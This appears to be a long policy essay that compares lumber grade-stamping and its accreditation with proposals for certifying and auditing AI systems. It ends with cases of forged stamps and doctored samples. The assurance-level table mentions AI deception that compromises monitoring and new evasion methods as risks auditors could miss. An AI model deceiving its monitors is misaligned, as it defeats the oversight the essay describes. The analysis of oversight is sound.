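Adding a tool to a model is more like putting a heavier load on a joist than like cutting it. A model that only answers questions about invoices can do limited harm, but with access to a bank account it can also pay them. A grade stamp still applies when the load changes because an engineer can redo the calculation with the same design values. AI has no equivalent calculation, so although a certificate could still support claims about the model's knowledge, somebody would have to test the model and its tools together. Brundage and colleagues point out that a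 model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still enable harm when other software has it carry out a long chain of actions. Strong controls can also make a risky model safer than tests of the model alone suggest.

The last change is to build the model into another firm's product. PS 20 does not cover trusses or I-joists, even if every piece of wood in them has a stamp. A truss has its own design drawing, and the designer uses the stamps only to determine what the parts can bear. Under the truss industry's standard, a manufacturer may substitute another grade of lumber if it equals or exceeds the specified grade on eight properties, including bending strength, stiffness and density. Otherwise a truss designer has to approve the change. An AI product could have a similar rule for replacing one certified model with another, but someone would first have to list the properties the product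 relies on, and nobody has a complete list for a general-purpose model.

Improving one AI system in a product can cause problems in another. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a hypothetical hospital that uses several AI systems in surgery. One estimates each patient's risk before the operation, and others use that score to suggest doses of anaesthetic and to decide how readily to sound an alarm on the ward. The maker of the first system then recalibrates it on newer patients, making it more accurate for the elderly. The unchanged ward system still applies thresholds that suited the old scores, so it may now miss patients who are getting worse, and certifying each system separately would not reveal this.

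### The European test for a substantial modification

The European Union's AI Act contains a legal version of the resawing rule. The Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, must pass a conformity assessment, which is a check against the Act's requirements.

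The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official text of the Act's definitions, defines a "substantial modification" as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under the Commission's *Recital 128*, the modified system counts as new and needs a new assessment. If another company made the change, that company becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. Similarly, a buyer who reworks lumber becomes responsible for it.

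The resawing rule depends on what somebody did to the board, whereas the European test depends on a change's effect and whether the provider had planned for it, neither of which a customer can easily see. CERRE traces the test to EU product law, where a change is substantial if it takes a product outside its original risk assessment, for instance by creating a new hazard. The Commission's guide to that law does not require manufacturers to repeat tests on aspects the change did not affect. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on how to apply the test to AI. CERRE recommends that the guidelines list changes that do and do not count as substantial, as existing guidance on medical device software does.

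PS 20 has no equivalent to the allowance for planned changes, so a mill cannot get advance approval for boards that its customers will rip later. The allowance is useful for AI systems that continue to learn in use, because their providers can describe the expected changes and set limits in the first assessment. It also gives every provider a reason to write that assessment broadly. A broad assessment will cost more at the start if the assessor examines the whole range of planned changes; otherwise, the certificate will cover changes that nobody has tested.

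The test also requires a first assessment to compare with, which general-purpose chat systems don't usually have. A company that uses such a system to build a tool for ranking CVs becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because it has given the system a high-risk purpose. The law is less clear about an employee in the personnel department who asks a general assistant to compare two candidates' degrees.

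### A hiring system with a new model

CERRE's main example is a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Suppose the retailer starts using it to choose existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. These changes are likely to be substantial. It is harder to classify the change if the retailer extends the system to all its vacancies, retrains it on the past year's applications or lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, or if a vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer one.

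To illustrate that last case with invented figures, suppose the original assessment found that the system wrongly rejected 6 percent of qualified applicants, both under and over 40. The new model wrongly rejects 3 percent of the younger group and 9 percent of the older one. If a quarter of the qualified applicants are over 40, the overall rate falls to 4.5 percent. The vendor could truthfully advertise an improvement, although a qualified older applicant is now three times as likely as a younger one to be turned away.

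The old certificate would still support some claims, because the new model need not affect how the retailer has a person review rejections or how the system keeps records. The accuracy and bias results would no longer apply. The vendor could get new results by running the original test applications through the new model, as long as nobody had used those applications to train or adjust it.

A small test could miss the problem. Among 400 qualified applicants, about 100 would be over 40, and the difference between 6 and 9 percent would be three people, which could easily happen by chance. With 1,600 applicants, the difference would be about 12 people out of 400, which would rarely happen by chance.

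Whether the law required a new assessment would depend partly on what the vendor wrote in the first one. If the vendor had planned to change models only while the error rate stayed at or below 6 percent in every age group, this change would exceed the limit. If the limit applied only to the error rate across all applicants, the vendor could argue that the change was within its plan.

### What existing AI certificates attest

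ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers an organisation's management system for AI, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and reviews it uses to control its AI work. The organisation has to assess its risks, decide what to do about them, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside certifier then checks that it does so.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for those certifiers, including the competence of their auditors. It is more like the criteria that grading agencies must meet than the grading rules. A customer who knows that a certifier meets ISO/IEC 42006 still has no direct information about a model.

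AIUC-1 is closer to a product certificate. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company introduced it in 2025 for AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks. It combines a review of a company's safeguards with technical tests of the agent. The company has to repeat the tests at least every quarter, which limits how long a result can remain out of date, but an agent's owner can still rewrite its instructions the day after a test.

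Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits of frontier developers. The levels differ in how long auditors work, what they may examine and what they could still miss.

| Level | Length of audit | What auditors may examine | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | One system, mainly from outside, with its safety filters on or off | Abilities that take skilled prompting to bring out; practices that differ from the documents |
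| 2 | Months | Key systems in more depth, sample logs, decision records and staff | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years | The internals of all models, training data and any company decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous | All of this, plus computing hardware and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

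At the first level, auditors would typically conclude that they found no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At the second level, they would also confirm that the model in use is the one they examined. The second premise depends on this check, but auditors at the first level take most of what the company tells them on trust. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected the second level to be ready by the middle of the year if companies invested in it.

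### Why certify a process

A certified management system does not imply a safe model. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't set a maximum failure rate or list abilities that a model must not have. Two certified companies could make opposite release decisions from the same test result, each following its own procedure. A company could follow a good procedure and still release a dangerous model because its tests missed the danger.

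Around 2010, the design values for southern pine also no longer fitted the wood. The boards that SPIB broke in tests belonged to the right grade, so checking the graders' work could not have revealed the problem.

There is still a good case for certifying processes, because they change more slowly than models. Brundage and colleagues expect some audit findings about AI systems to become misleading within days or weeks. They would therefore examine a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review major releases as they happen, and monitor fast-changing settings automatically.

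Cost is another reason to prefer continuous oversight to a separate audit of each model. The paper's very rough estimate for a first-level audit is $300,000 to $600,000, so a developer that released six models a year and bought an audit for each would spend $1.8 million to $3.6 million. By the same estimate, continuous oversight at one of the upper levels would cost several million dollars a year, though auditors do not currently know how to provide it.

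Some risks are visible only to an auditor who looks at the whole company. Tests of a public chatbot would not reveal a riskier model that staff use internally, or poor security that could let a thief copy the stored model and run it without the public version's filters.

Grading agencies rely on process checks too, but their inspectors can also pull boards from a stack and compare them with the published limits for No. 2 lumber. A process certificate for AI would be more useful if it were tied to something equally easy to check. For example, a developer could keep records showing that each released version passed named tests within stated limits, and let the certifier check that the versions in use are the ones that passed.

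Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system. If any of these changed materially, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until auditors had reviewed it. Auditors do not yet agree on how large a change must be to count as material. They could begin to find out by retesting systems after many ordinary updates and recording which kinds of update changed the results.

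## Who supervises the inspectors, and who pays them

A sawmill pays the agency that inspects its lumber and can hire a different agency if it dislikes the first. An AI developer that hired its own auditor would have the same power. The third premise, that the checkers are independent and supervised, holds only if something keeps them strict with the companies that pay them.

### What an inspector does at the mill

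ALSC's regulations of November 2025 require an agency to inspect each mill at least twelve times a year. The Canadian equivalent, CLSAB's *Regulations* (2026), sets the same minimum and spaces the visits about a month apart. At each visit, the inspector takes boards that the mill's graders have already stamped and regrades each one. The results are recorded by item, meaning lumber of one grade and size, such as No. 2 2x8s of any length.

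Because graders' judgments differ, both sets of rules tolerate up to 5 percent of boards below the stamped grade. But the Canadian rules forbid anyone to design or adjust a grading system to include off-grade boards deliberately. Without that rule, a mill could set a computerised scanner to pass No. 3 boards as No. 2, up to the 5 percent limit, and sell them at the No. 2 price.

If 7.5 percent or more of an item is below grade, the mill must hold that lumber until the agency verifies that it complies, which usually means regrading it. A separate 5 percent limit applies to the average of all items sampled in a month.

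Suppose an inspector samples three items and finds that 3 percent of the 2x4s, 5 percent of the 2x6s and 8 percent of the 2x8s are below grade. The 2x8s are over the 7.5 percent limit for a single item, so the mill must hold and regrade them, but it can still ship the 2x4s and 2x6s. The average of the three items is about 5.3 percent, which is over the 5 percent limit for the average, so the agency must also inspect the mill more often and do whatever else it thinks necessary to prevent a recurrence. The extra inspections continue until the average is 5 percent or less and no item reaches 7.5 percent.

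A mill can exceed one limit without exceeding the other. Results of 5, 5 and 7 percent average 5.7 percent, so they would bring extra inspections, but the mill would not have to hold any lumber. Results of 1, 1 and 8 percent average only 3.3 percent, but the mill would have to hold the third item. For a mill with fewer than three items a month, the Canadian rules use a rolling average of its last three inspections.

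Chance affects these results, but it matters less with monthly visits. If exactly 5 percent of the boards in an item are below grade, an inspector who regrades 200 of them has about an 8 percent chance of finding at least 15 bad ones, enough to hold the item. If 10 percent are below grade, the chance is about 91 percent. A mill that consistently had 10 percent below grade would have less than a 1 percent chance of getting through two such inspections without a hold.

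In Canada, an agency need visit a portable sawmill only six times a year, half the usual number, if the mill cuts less than 75,000 board feet annually, has at least six months' experience in the programme, reports its output every month and tells the agency when it is stamping. New Hampshire's certificates for native lumber exempt small mills from outside inspections.

Buyers can also start an inspection. Under NIST's standard, a disputed item counts as the grade on the invoice if at least 95 percent of it is that grade or better. Otherwise, the seller normally has to take back the below-grade pieces.

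### Checking the agencies' work

An agency that wanted to please a mill could visit every month and ignore any problems it found. The accreditor, ALSC, therefore repeats some of the agency's work by sending its own field representatives to randomly selected mills without warning. Follow-up visits are mandatory after a failure, to confirm that the mill has corrected the problem.

In Canada, the accreditor must sample enough of an agency's mills to represent the agency's total shipments, and it uses the results to judge the agency's competence. If an agency's inspectors were lenient, its quarterly reports would differ from the accreditor's findings. The accreditor can also require an agency's inspectors to accompany its staff and grade lumber in front of them.

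Both countries also check lumber after it leaves the mill. A mill that expects its monthly inspector can put its best grader on that shift, but it cannot easily prepare every shipment for a check at a distant lumber yard. When CLSAB finds seriously misgraded lumber at a yard, the agency whose mark is on it must reinspect it. If more than 5 percent is below grade, the mill pays for the reinspection; otherwise CLSAB does.

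An agency that breaks the rules can lose its accreditation, and with it the right to let mills use its mark. Under NIST's standard, anyone affected by a decision of the Board of Review can demand a hearing and bring a lawyer and evidence, and the Board must publish its official actions within 30 days. Publicity matters because an agency's business depends on confidence in its mark, and a public sanction gives mills and builders a reason to avoid the mark.

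Withdrawing an agency's accreditation would disrupt every mill it served, so an accreditor might hesitate to do it over a few bad inspections. CLSAB can also impose lesser penalties. A review panel can order an agency to change its procedures, fine it, put it on probation or suspend it, and can make it pay for the extra supervision. Nobody connected with the agency or with a direct competitor may sit on the panel. The heaviest penalty is loss of accreditation, but the agency may apply again after 30 days and would then spend a year on probation.

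### Who pays whom

NIST's standard bars any single producer from controlling the agency that inspects its lumber. It also forbids the Board of Review to accredit a buyer's service to inspect the buyer's own purchases, so a large home builder could not run an agency that always found fault with its suppliers' lumber. CLSAB also bars inspectors from working for mills, wholesalers or buyers.

But mills can still run an agency together. WWPA both represents sawmills and supervises their grading, and the 1940 decree let southern mills elect the governors of SPIB. Competition among the mills helps protect against false grading. If one mill sells No. 3 boards as No. 2, the others lose sales to it, and they also suffer if builders stop trusting the mark. They have less reason, though, to object to a practice that benefits all of them, such as responding slowly when wood gets weaker.

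The agencies have considerable influence over their own accreditor. The Board of Review's three members come from outside the agencies, but the agencies' representatives on ALSC nominate two of them. All of ALSC's members vote on the nominees, and the agencies hold 13 of the 24 seats that the standard allots to particular groups. The other 11 go to retailers, builders, engineers and other users and sellers of wood. The Secretary of Commerce can also appoint members to represent the general public and change the balance if one interest dominates.

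Money moves along the same chain, from mills to the agencies, from the agencies to ALSC, and from ALSC to the Board. At the top of the chain, the standard limits the influence that payers have. ALSC charges every agency at the same proportionate rate and may collect only what the system costs to run. An agency that has not paid within 60 days of notice loses its accreditation, so it cannot pressure the Board by withholding money. A Board member can be removed only if two-thirds of ALSC's members and the Commerce Department agree.

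The link between mills and agencies is harder to weaken, because a mill can choose its agency. Both countries' regulations stop a mill from using that choice to escape punishment. If an agency suspends a mill, no other agency may normally take it on for 180 days. In Canada, a warning also blocks a move for 60 days. The mill can change sooner if the first agency reinstates it, or if CLSAB supervises the move and is satisfied that the mill will comply and is not trying to evade the penalty. The accreditor tells all the agencies about each warning and suspension, so no agency can claim it didn't know.

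A mill in good standing can switch agencies because it finds the inspectors too strict. In Canada, the new agency must ask the old one about unresolved problems, report them to the Canadian Lumber Standards Accreditation Board (CLSAB) and resolve them. This stops the mill from escaping a bad record by switching, but an agency may still go easy on a mill for fear of losing its business.

The more mills an agency serves, the less it loses when one leaves. ALSC counts 24 agencies and about 900 mills, an average of more than 37 mills each. An average agency would lose less than 3 percent of its clients if one mill left, but all of them if it lost its accreditation. Strict inspection is therefore usually safer for the agency, provided that the accreditor is likely to notice lenient inspection.

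That reasoning explains why the system could work, but does not prove that the system works. Nobody has randomly assigned sawmills to supervised or unsupervised agencies, but economists have run an experiment of that kind on pollution auditors in India.

### The experiment in Gujarat

In 1996 a court in the Indian state of Gujarat set up a system of private environmental audits for highly polluting factories. Each factory hired and paid an audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution and sent a report to the state's regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the auditors would report more honestly if the factories no longer chose or paid them.

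The old system had many written safeguards. Audit teams needed certain technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. An auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose certification. A plant that failed to submit an audit could be shut down.

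Yet auditors and factory managers told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. That was less than the cost of taking the required readings, so some auditors were presumably not taking them all. The regulator believed the reports were too unreliable to use, and its review of them was little more than a formality.

The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose half the plants in each region for a new system with four changes:

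1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid every auditor a flat fee, which was high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency returned to a random sample of plants without warning, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors knew that the chance of such a back-check was 20 percent.
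4. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

A 20 percent chance of a back-check is more of a deterrent than it may appear, because the risk accumulates across reports. An auditor who falsified ten reports, each with an independent 20 percent chance of a back-check, had about an 89 percent chance of having at least one checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

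To check the honesty of the old system, the researchers also had the technical agencies take unannounced readings at some plants still using it. In 29 percent of cases, the auditor had reported a reading within the legal limit when the true level was above it. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, perhaps because a very low figure would have looked suspicious. The gap was especially large for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke. According to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013), 59 percent of plants exceeded the particulate limit, but ordinary audits showed only 7 percent doing so.

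Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a false pass. This was a drop of 23 percentage points, which would bring the rate from 29 percent to roughly 6. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully when the factory was not their client. This makes it unlikely that the new system merely attracted more honest people.

A separate survey, taken about six months after the last audit visits, found that average pollution at plants under the new system had also fallen, by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report. Honest audits might have changed little if the regulator had been unwilling to punish anyone.

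Gujarat's pollution board later adopted much of the system. 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research, reports that the board's leaders in 2012 approved random assignment, predetermined fees and rechecks by academic experts, and put them into effect in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also credits the experiment with prompting the reform.

### Which part of the reform lumber has

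Lumber has the back-checks but not the other parts of the Gujarat reform. The table compares the two systems.

| | Who chooses the inspector | Who pays | Who repeats the inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lumber | The mill, with limits on leaving after a warning or suspension | The mill | The accreditor, at random |
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | Hardly anyone |
| Gujarat, experiment | The researchers, at random | A central fund | Independent technical agencies, at random |

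The Gujarat experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the back-checks, because every plant under the new system got all the changes together. Defenders of the lumber system would have a stronger case if the back-checks produced most of it. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in its own right, but it comes from comparing the two years, not from random assignment.

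They also cite research on hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely. This suggests that a generous fee would not have been enough without back-checks, but it does not show that back-checks would have been enough if the factories had kept choosing their auditors.

The material itself also makes lumber grades easier to check than smoke readings. A badly graded board keeps its knots and its stamp, so an inspector can prove the mistake weeks later at a lumber yard. Factory smoke blows away before anyone can measure it again, so an auditor whose reading was too low can say that the factory was running more cleanly that day. AI tests could be checked later too if developers had to keep the tested version and full records of each run, because a second team could then repeat the test on the same system.

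### Who should choose and pay AI auditors

AI developers currently have more control over their auditors than sawmills do. A mill cannot keep the accreditor out of a lumber yard or limit the inspection to 2x4s. Brundage and colleagues report that AI developers who let outsiders see non-public information usually do so under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public seldom learns. The developer can substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether anyone publishes the results.

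One proposal for frontier AI audits would leave the work to private firms and nonprofits but restrict dealings between auditors and developers. Both sides would disclose their financial ties. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a developer to shop for a lenient auditor. People moving between developers and auditors, in either direction, would face a waiting period. Auditors would choose their own tests and criteria. Developers could correct factual errors in a draft but could not otherwise influence its conclusions.

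The paper also leaves open how to pay auditors so that they depend less on the companies they audit, and it calls for urgent work on the problem. Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. They know this work first-hand, and their employers could gain from a larger market for it.

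The paper's "auditor of auditors" would be a nonprofit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of companies listed on American stock markets. The board decides who may perform these audits, investigates auditors and sets fines. For AI, the government would have the final say over the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The accounting precedent suggests that it is hard to take the choice of auditor away from the client. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock markets, testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

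Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a system called regulatory markets. The government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators that showed they could achieve them. Every developer would have to buy regulation from one of these firms. The best argument for the system is that governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep their rules up to date. Private regulators competing for clients could pay for expertise and would have a reason to invent better and cheaper methods.

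Lumber agencies also compete for mills by offering lower fees or quicker service, but they have to grade to approved rules, so a No. 2 joist has the same knot limits whichever agency stamps it. Under NIST's standard, the Board of Review is not to certify a second set of rules for a species and region if the existing rules are adequate and open to everyone on equal terms. Hadfield's private regulators would compete over their methods of regulating. That would give them more room to invent, but also more room to attract clients by being less strict.

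The government would have to detect such leniency from the results. It could do this for common harms, such as minor crashes by self-driving cars, because a lenient regulator's clients would soon have more of them. Leniency about rare catastrophes would be much harder to detect, because two regulators could both have perfect records for years even if one let its clients take ten times the risk. The Board of Review judges an agency by sending someone to regrade the boards, rather than waiting for floors to collapse. A government that licensed private AI regulators would need a similar way to check their work.

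Dean Ball's version of private governance is voluntary. A government commission would license private bodies to set standards for AI developers and check that they complied. A developer that joined and met the standards would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by other people misusing its models. Ball argues that nobody yet knows the right rules for frontier AI, so several bodies should be able to try different ones, and developers should benefit from taking part. The commission could withdraw the licence of a body that ignored its members' violations. Some American bills for independent verification organisations (IVOs) contain similar bargains.

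Legal protection could make the conflict of interest worse, because the developer would be paying for a certificate that might save it billions of dollars in court. A sawmill gains access to the market from its stamp, but it gains nothing comparable from using a lenient agency. On the other hand, the threat of withdrawing the body's licence would be strong if all its clients could lose their legal protection as a result. Clients would then have a reason to choose a body that the commission trusted, and to complain about members that put its licence at risk.

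The AI Frontiers essay on IVOs objects to letting developers choose their certifiers at all. One answer is to assign certifiers at random, as in Gujarat, and another is to make somebody else bear the cost of a mistake.

### Insurance as an alternative

Under mandatory insurance, a developer could not release a powerful model without a policy covering the harm the model might cause. The insurer would decide which tests to require, hire the testers and raise premiums for developers that did badly. An auditor hired by a developer may lose the client by reporting a problem, whereas an insurer has a reason to find the problem because it may have to pay for the damage. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who co-wrote the frontier auditing paper, has argued for compulsory liability insurance for risky AI systems.

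Lumber has a partial precedent in FHA, the mortgage insurer that extended its grade-mark requirement in 1960. To get accurate grades, FHA relied on agencies recognised by ALSC, an existing accreditor, rather than sending its own graders to the mills.

An insurer's interest in safety is limited to the losses it would have to pay. Suppose, using invented figures, that a failure would do $50 billion of damage, the policy pays at most $1 billion, and a thorough yearly audit would cut the chance of failure from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. The audit would save society an average of $250 million a year but save the insurer only $5 million of that in claims, so the insurer would not buy it if it cost $8 million.

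A higher policy limit would help, but no private insurer could pay for the worst outcomes that AI researchers worry about. Insurers also set prices from records of past losses, and few exist for a new kind of model. Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers have asked to exclude AI from their policies, and urge governments to accept or reject these requests quickly so that everyone knows who is covered. They also recommend that governments buy only from frontier developers with explicit insurance for AI risks.

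Mandatory insurance is therefore more promising for frequent, moderate losses, such as refunds wrongly given by a customer service system. Insurers would soon learn which tests predicted such losses, and a careless insurer would lose money. Insurers would get almost as little feedback about rare disasters as anyone else.

### The case against an industry body

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to a self-regulatory body for AI, in which the industry would write and enforce its own rules with the government's backing. Critics of such bodies commonly argue that the largest companies can send the most staff to committees and can best afford the requirements those committees adopt, so a small competitor may face rules that its rivals wrote. Another argument is that a private body may exercise public power without the openness and fair procedures that the law requires of a government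 agency.

Lumber's history supports the first objection, since the government accused the Southern Pine Association of harming small mills, and large mills later had more votes in SPIB's elections. It also offers some remedies. PS 20 requires the Board of Review to serve every affected party on equal terms, and an agency need not join a trade association to use it. Grading rules must be available to all mills without discrimination. The rights to a hearing and to prompt publication of decisions address much of the second objection. But these protections came with a court decree and the Commerce Department's supervision, and critics of self-regulation could reasonably reply that an industry body without such oversight would be less fair.

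A purely governmental inspector would avoid the industry's conflict of interest but have others. Officials may be slow to approve a product that helps many people if they expect to be blamed for any accident, and a government that buys a lot of AI may favour some developers over others.

### Access and expertise

A grader needs to see all four faces of a board, and the mill has no reason to hide them. The standard licence for a Canadian mill also authorizes CLSAB to check the mill's lumber anywhere. AI auditors, however, need information that developers have good reasons to keep secret. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors access to models' internals and training history, records of how the company uses its computers, minutes of safety decisions, and staff, to the extent that each audit requires.

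They suggest several ways to protect this information. A few members of an audit team could examine the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI systems could summarise records too sensitive to share directly. The public could read a shortened report, while the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator received the full text.

Back-checks would expose a developer's secrets to more people, because a second team repeating part of an audit would need the same access as the first. They would cost relatively little, though. Based on Brundage and colleagues' rough estimate of audit costs, a one-in-five chance of a back-check would add an average of $60,000 to $120,000 to a first-level audit, if repeating the audit cost as much as doing it the first time.

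Finding qualified AI auditors may be harder than funding them. A mill can train its own employees as graders, and an agency can test them on boards whose correct grade experienced inspectors already know. Frontier AI auditors have no such known answers for the risks that matter most. They have to understand how models work, how to bring out their abilities, how thieves might steal them and how companies make decisions. Brundage and colleagues recommend that organisations without all these skills work together, and that an accreditation programme offer certificates at several levels and in particular specialities.

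Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them. A waiting period before they could become auditors would protect independence but shrink an already small pool of candidates. Developers can also afford to hire good auditors away. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer next year may be as reluctant to offend it as one whose firm depends on its fees, and paying the firm from a central fund would not reduce the influence of a possible job.

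### Nine hundred mills and a handful of developers

Several of the safeguards in lumber grading depend on there being many mills. If one mill left, the average agency would lose less than 3 percent of its clients. Suppose five frontier AI developers divided their audits among three firms, so that two firms had two clients each and the third had one. A firm could then lose half or all of its frontier business by writing one unwelcome report.

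Credit ratings offer some evidence that it matters who pays the inspector. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

Random assignment would also work less well with three audit firms than in Gujarat, where a factory could not predict which of many firms it would get. A developer would have a one-in-three chance of getting its favourite each time. The assigned firm might need months to learn how the company's systems worked, and a new assignment every year would waste much of that effort. A regulator could assign auditors for several years at a time, but each auditor would then grow closer to the company.

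The accreditor would have the same difficulty judging the auditors. The Board of Review can compare agencies across dozens of mills and thousands of boards, so a lenient agency stands out. An accreditor of frontier AI auditors might have two or three audits a year from each auditor, and the audited companies would differ in many ways. If one auditor reported fewer problems than the others, its clients might simply be safer.

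With so few companies, however, an accreditor would not have to sample. ALSC cannot put somebody in each of 900 mills every day, but a well-funded accreditor could keep a permanent team at each of five developers and take part in every audit. The cost would be small compared with what the developers spend on their models. A levy on all developers at a uniform rate, like the one ALSC charges its agencies, could pay both the auditors and the accreditor, so no developer could threaten to take its money elsewhere.

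Most companies that use AI are not frontier developers. Thousands of firms build products on other companies' models, and a certifier of hiring tools or customer service agents could have hundreds of clients, so losing a few would not threaten its business. An accreditor could make unannounced visits to repeat the tests on a random sample of products, and could stop a company that failed from going straight to another certifier. The lumber rules could apply to this market with few changes.

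## False stamps and unrepresentative samples

An accreditor can repeat the work of the agencies it supervises, but when a mill forges a stamp, there is no agency to check. A repeat test also reveals little if the mill chooses the samples both times. The fourth premise of the argument from precedent is that false certificates are discovered often enough, and have serious enough consequences for the cheat, that honest ones remain believable. The wood products industry has had cases of forged stamps, doctored samples and allegedly lax certifiers. The cases of doctored samples and allegedly lax certifiers involve plywood and similar panels, which have their own standards, PS 1 and PS 2, and no single accreditor like lumber's Board of Review.

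### Forged and lookalike stamps

In June 2026 the president of CLSAB, Canada's lumber accreditor, warned building officials about fraudulent stamps seen around Vancouver. According to *Fraudulent Grade and HT Stamps* (Dentelbeck, 2026), the stamps named an accredited agency, CSI, and a mill number, 181, but CSI had not approved them and did not supervise the facility using them. The heat-treatment (HT) mark was also false, because the facility was not registered to heat-treat lumber.

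A building inspector who recognised the agency's initials would have had little reason to suspect the stamp. Looking up the mill number in CLSAB's list might have exposed the forgery, unless the forger had used a real mill's number. Dentelbeck asked anyone who found the wood in a building to contact CLSAB about making the building comply with the code, but did not say who had noticed the stamps, how long they had been in use or how much lumber carried them. The forgery may have gone unnoticed for some time.

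Stamps from unaccredited organisations turn up more often than forgeries of an accredited agency's mark. The Canadian Lumber Standards Accreditation Board's *CLSAB Notices for Building Officials* (2026) lists nine notices about unrecognised stamps from January 2021 to August 2025, and only the Vancouver notice has "fraudulent" in its title. An unrecognised stamp may be applied in good faith, for example by a foreign mill that graded the wood under its own country's rules, but builders could mistake it for an accredited one. After the "No. 2" stamp appeared at a New York port in 2020, Kretschmann's *Non-ALS Stamp* (2020) warned New Jersey's building code office that the wood had no approved design values, even if the stamp suggested otherwise.

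In another case, Kretschmann (2022), in *Non-ALS Stamp Observed in New York*, reported a stamp seen in a Facebook group connected with a portable sawmill. The sawmill's owner did not subscribe to any accredited agency, and the stamp omitted the species and moisture content. Such stamps are found only when someone who knows the real marks happens to see them, so the number of notices is a poor guide to the number of false stamps.

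AI certificates should be easier to protect from forgery than lumber stamps. A certifier could publish a register of every certificate it has issued, where customers could look up the developer, model version and date in a minute. Protecting customers from a genuine certificate based on a doctored sample is much harder.

### The "test board" at Olathe

Louisiana-Pacific made oriented strand board (OSB), a panel of wood strands pressed together with resin, at a mill in Olathe, Colorado. The panels carried the trademark of APA, a trade association that tests and certifies panels for its members. In 1995 a federal grand jury indicted the company, the mill's former manager and its former superintendent on 56 counts.

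Thirty of those counts concerned pollution, according to the summary in *L-P Bolstered By Changes, Buffeted By Charges*. They accused the defendants of tampering with an air monitor and giving the authorities false figures. Another 25, for mail and wire fraud, concerned the panels, and the remaining one was for conspiracy. Prosecutors alleged that the mill had sold substandard panels under APA's trademark while routinely sending APA specially made samples, known as "superboard". BuildingGreen's *Louisuiana-Pacific Accused of Falsifying Pollution Emission Data* (1995) reports that people at the company allegedly also called these samples "APA board" and "test board". The alleged scheme ran from 1989 to 1994, according to JLC's *Eight-Penny News*.

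If the allegation was true, APA could have tested every sample correctly and still reached the wrong conclusion about the panels on sale. The In-Grade researchers avoided this problem by choosing their own boards at the mills.

The company and the two men initially pleaded not guilty. Harry Merlo, the company's chairman, told customers not to worry about the panels they had bought and said the company had commissioned an independent investigation. In late July 1995, the board of directors removed Merlo and the rest of senior management.

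In May 1998 Louisiana-Pacific pleaded guilty to 18 felonies. *If I Believed in Hell, This Could Be No Worse* reports that the company had to pay $31.5 million for the mail fraud, plus a fine of $5.5 million for its remaining crimes, among them conspiracy to violate the Clean Air Act. The fine was a record under that Act. The mill's manager went to prison for five months, and its superintendent received a $10,000 fine, home detention and probation. The plea establishes that the company committed mail fraud, but the details about superboard come from the indictment and were never tested at trial.

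It is less clear who noticed the special samples. Neighbours had complained for years about the mill's smoke, and Solberg's *Judge disciplines L-P* describes undercover agents who visited Olathe dressed as farmers. That explains how the authorities learned about the pollution. The product charges appeared in the same indictment, so the pollution investigation, rather than APA's tests, may have uncovered the fraud too.

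### Brazilian plywood and its certifiers

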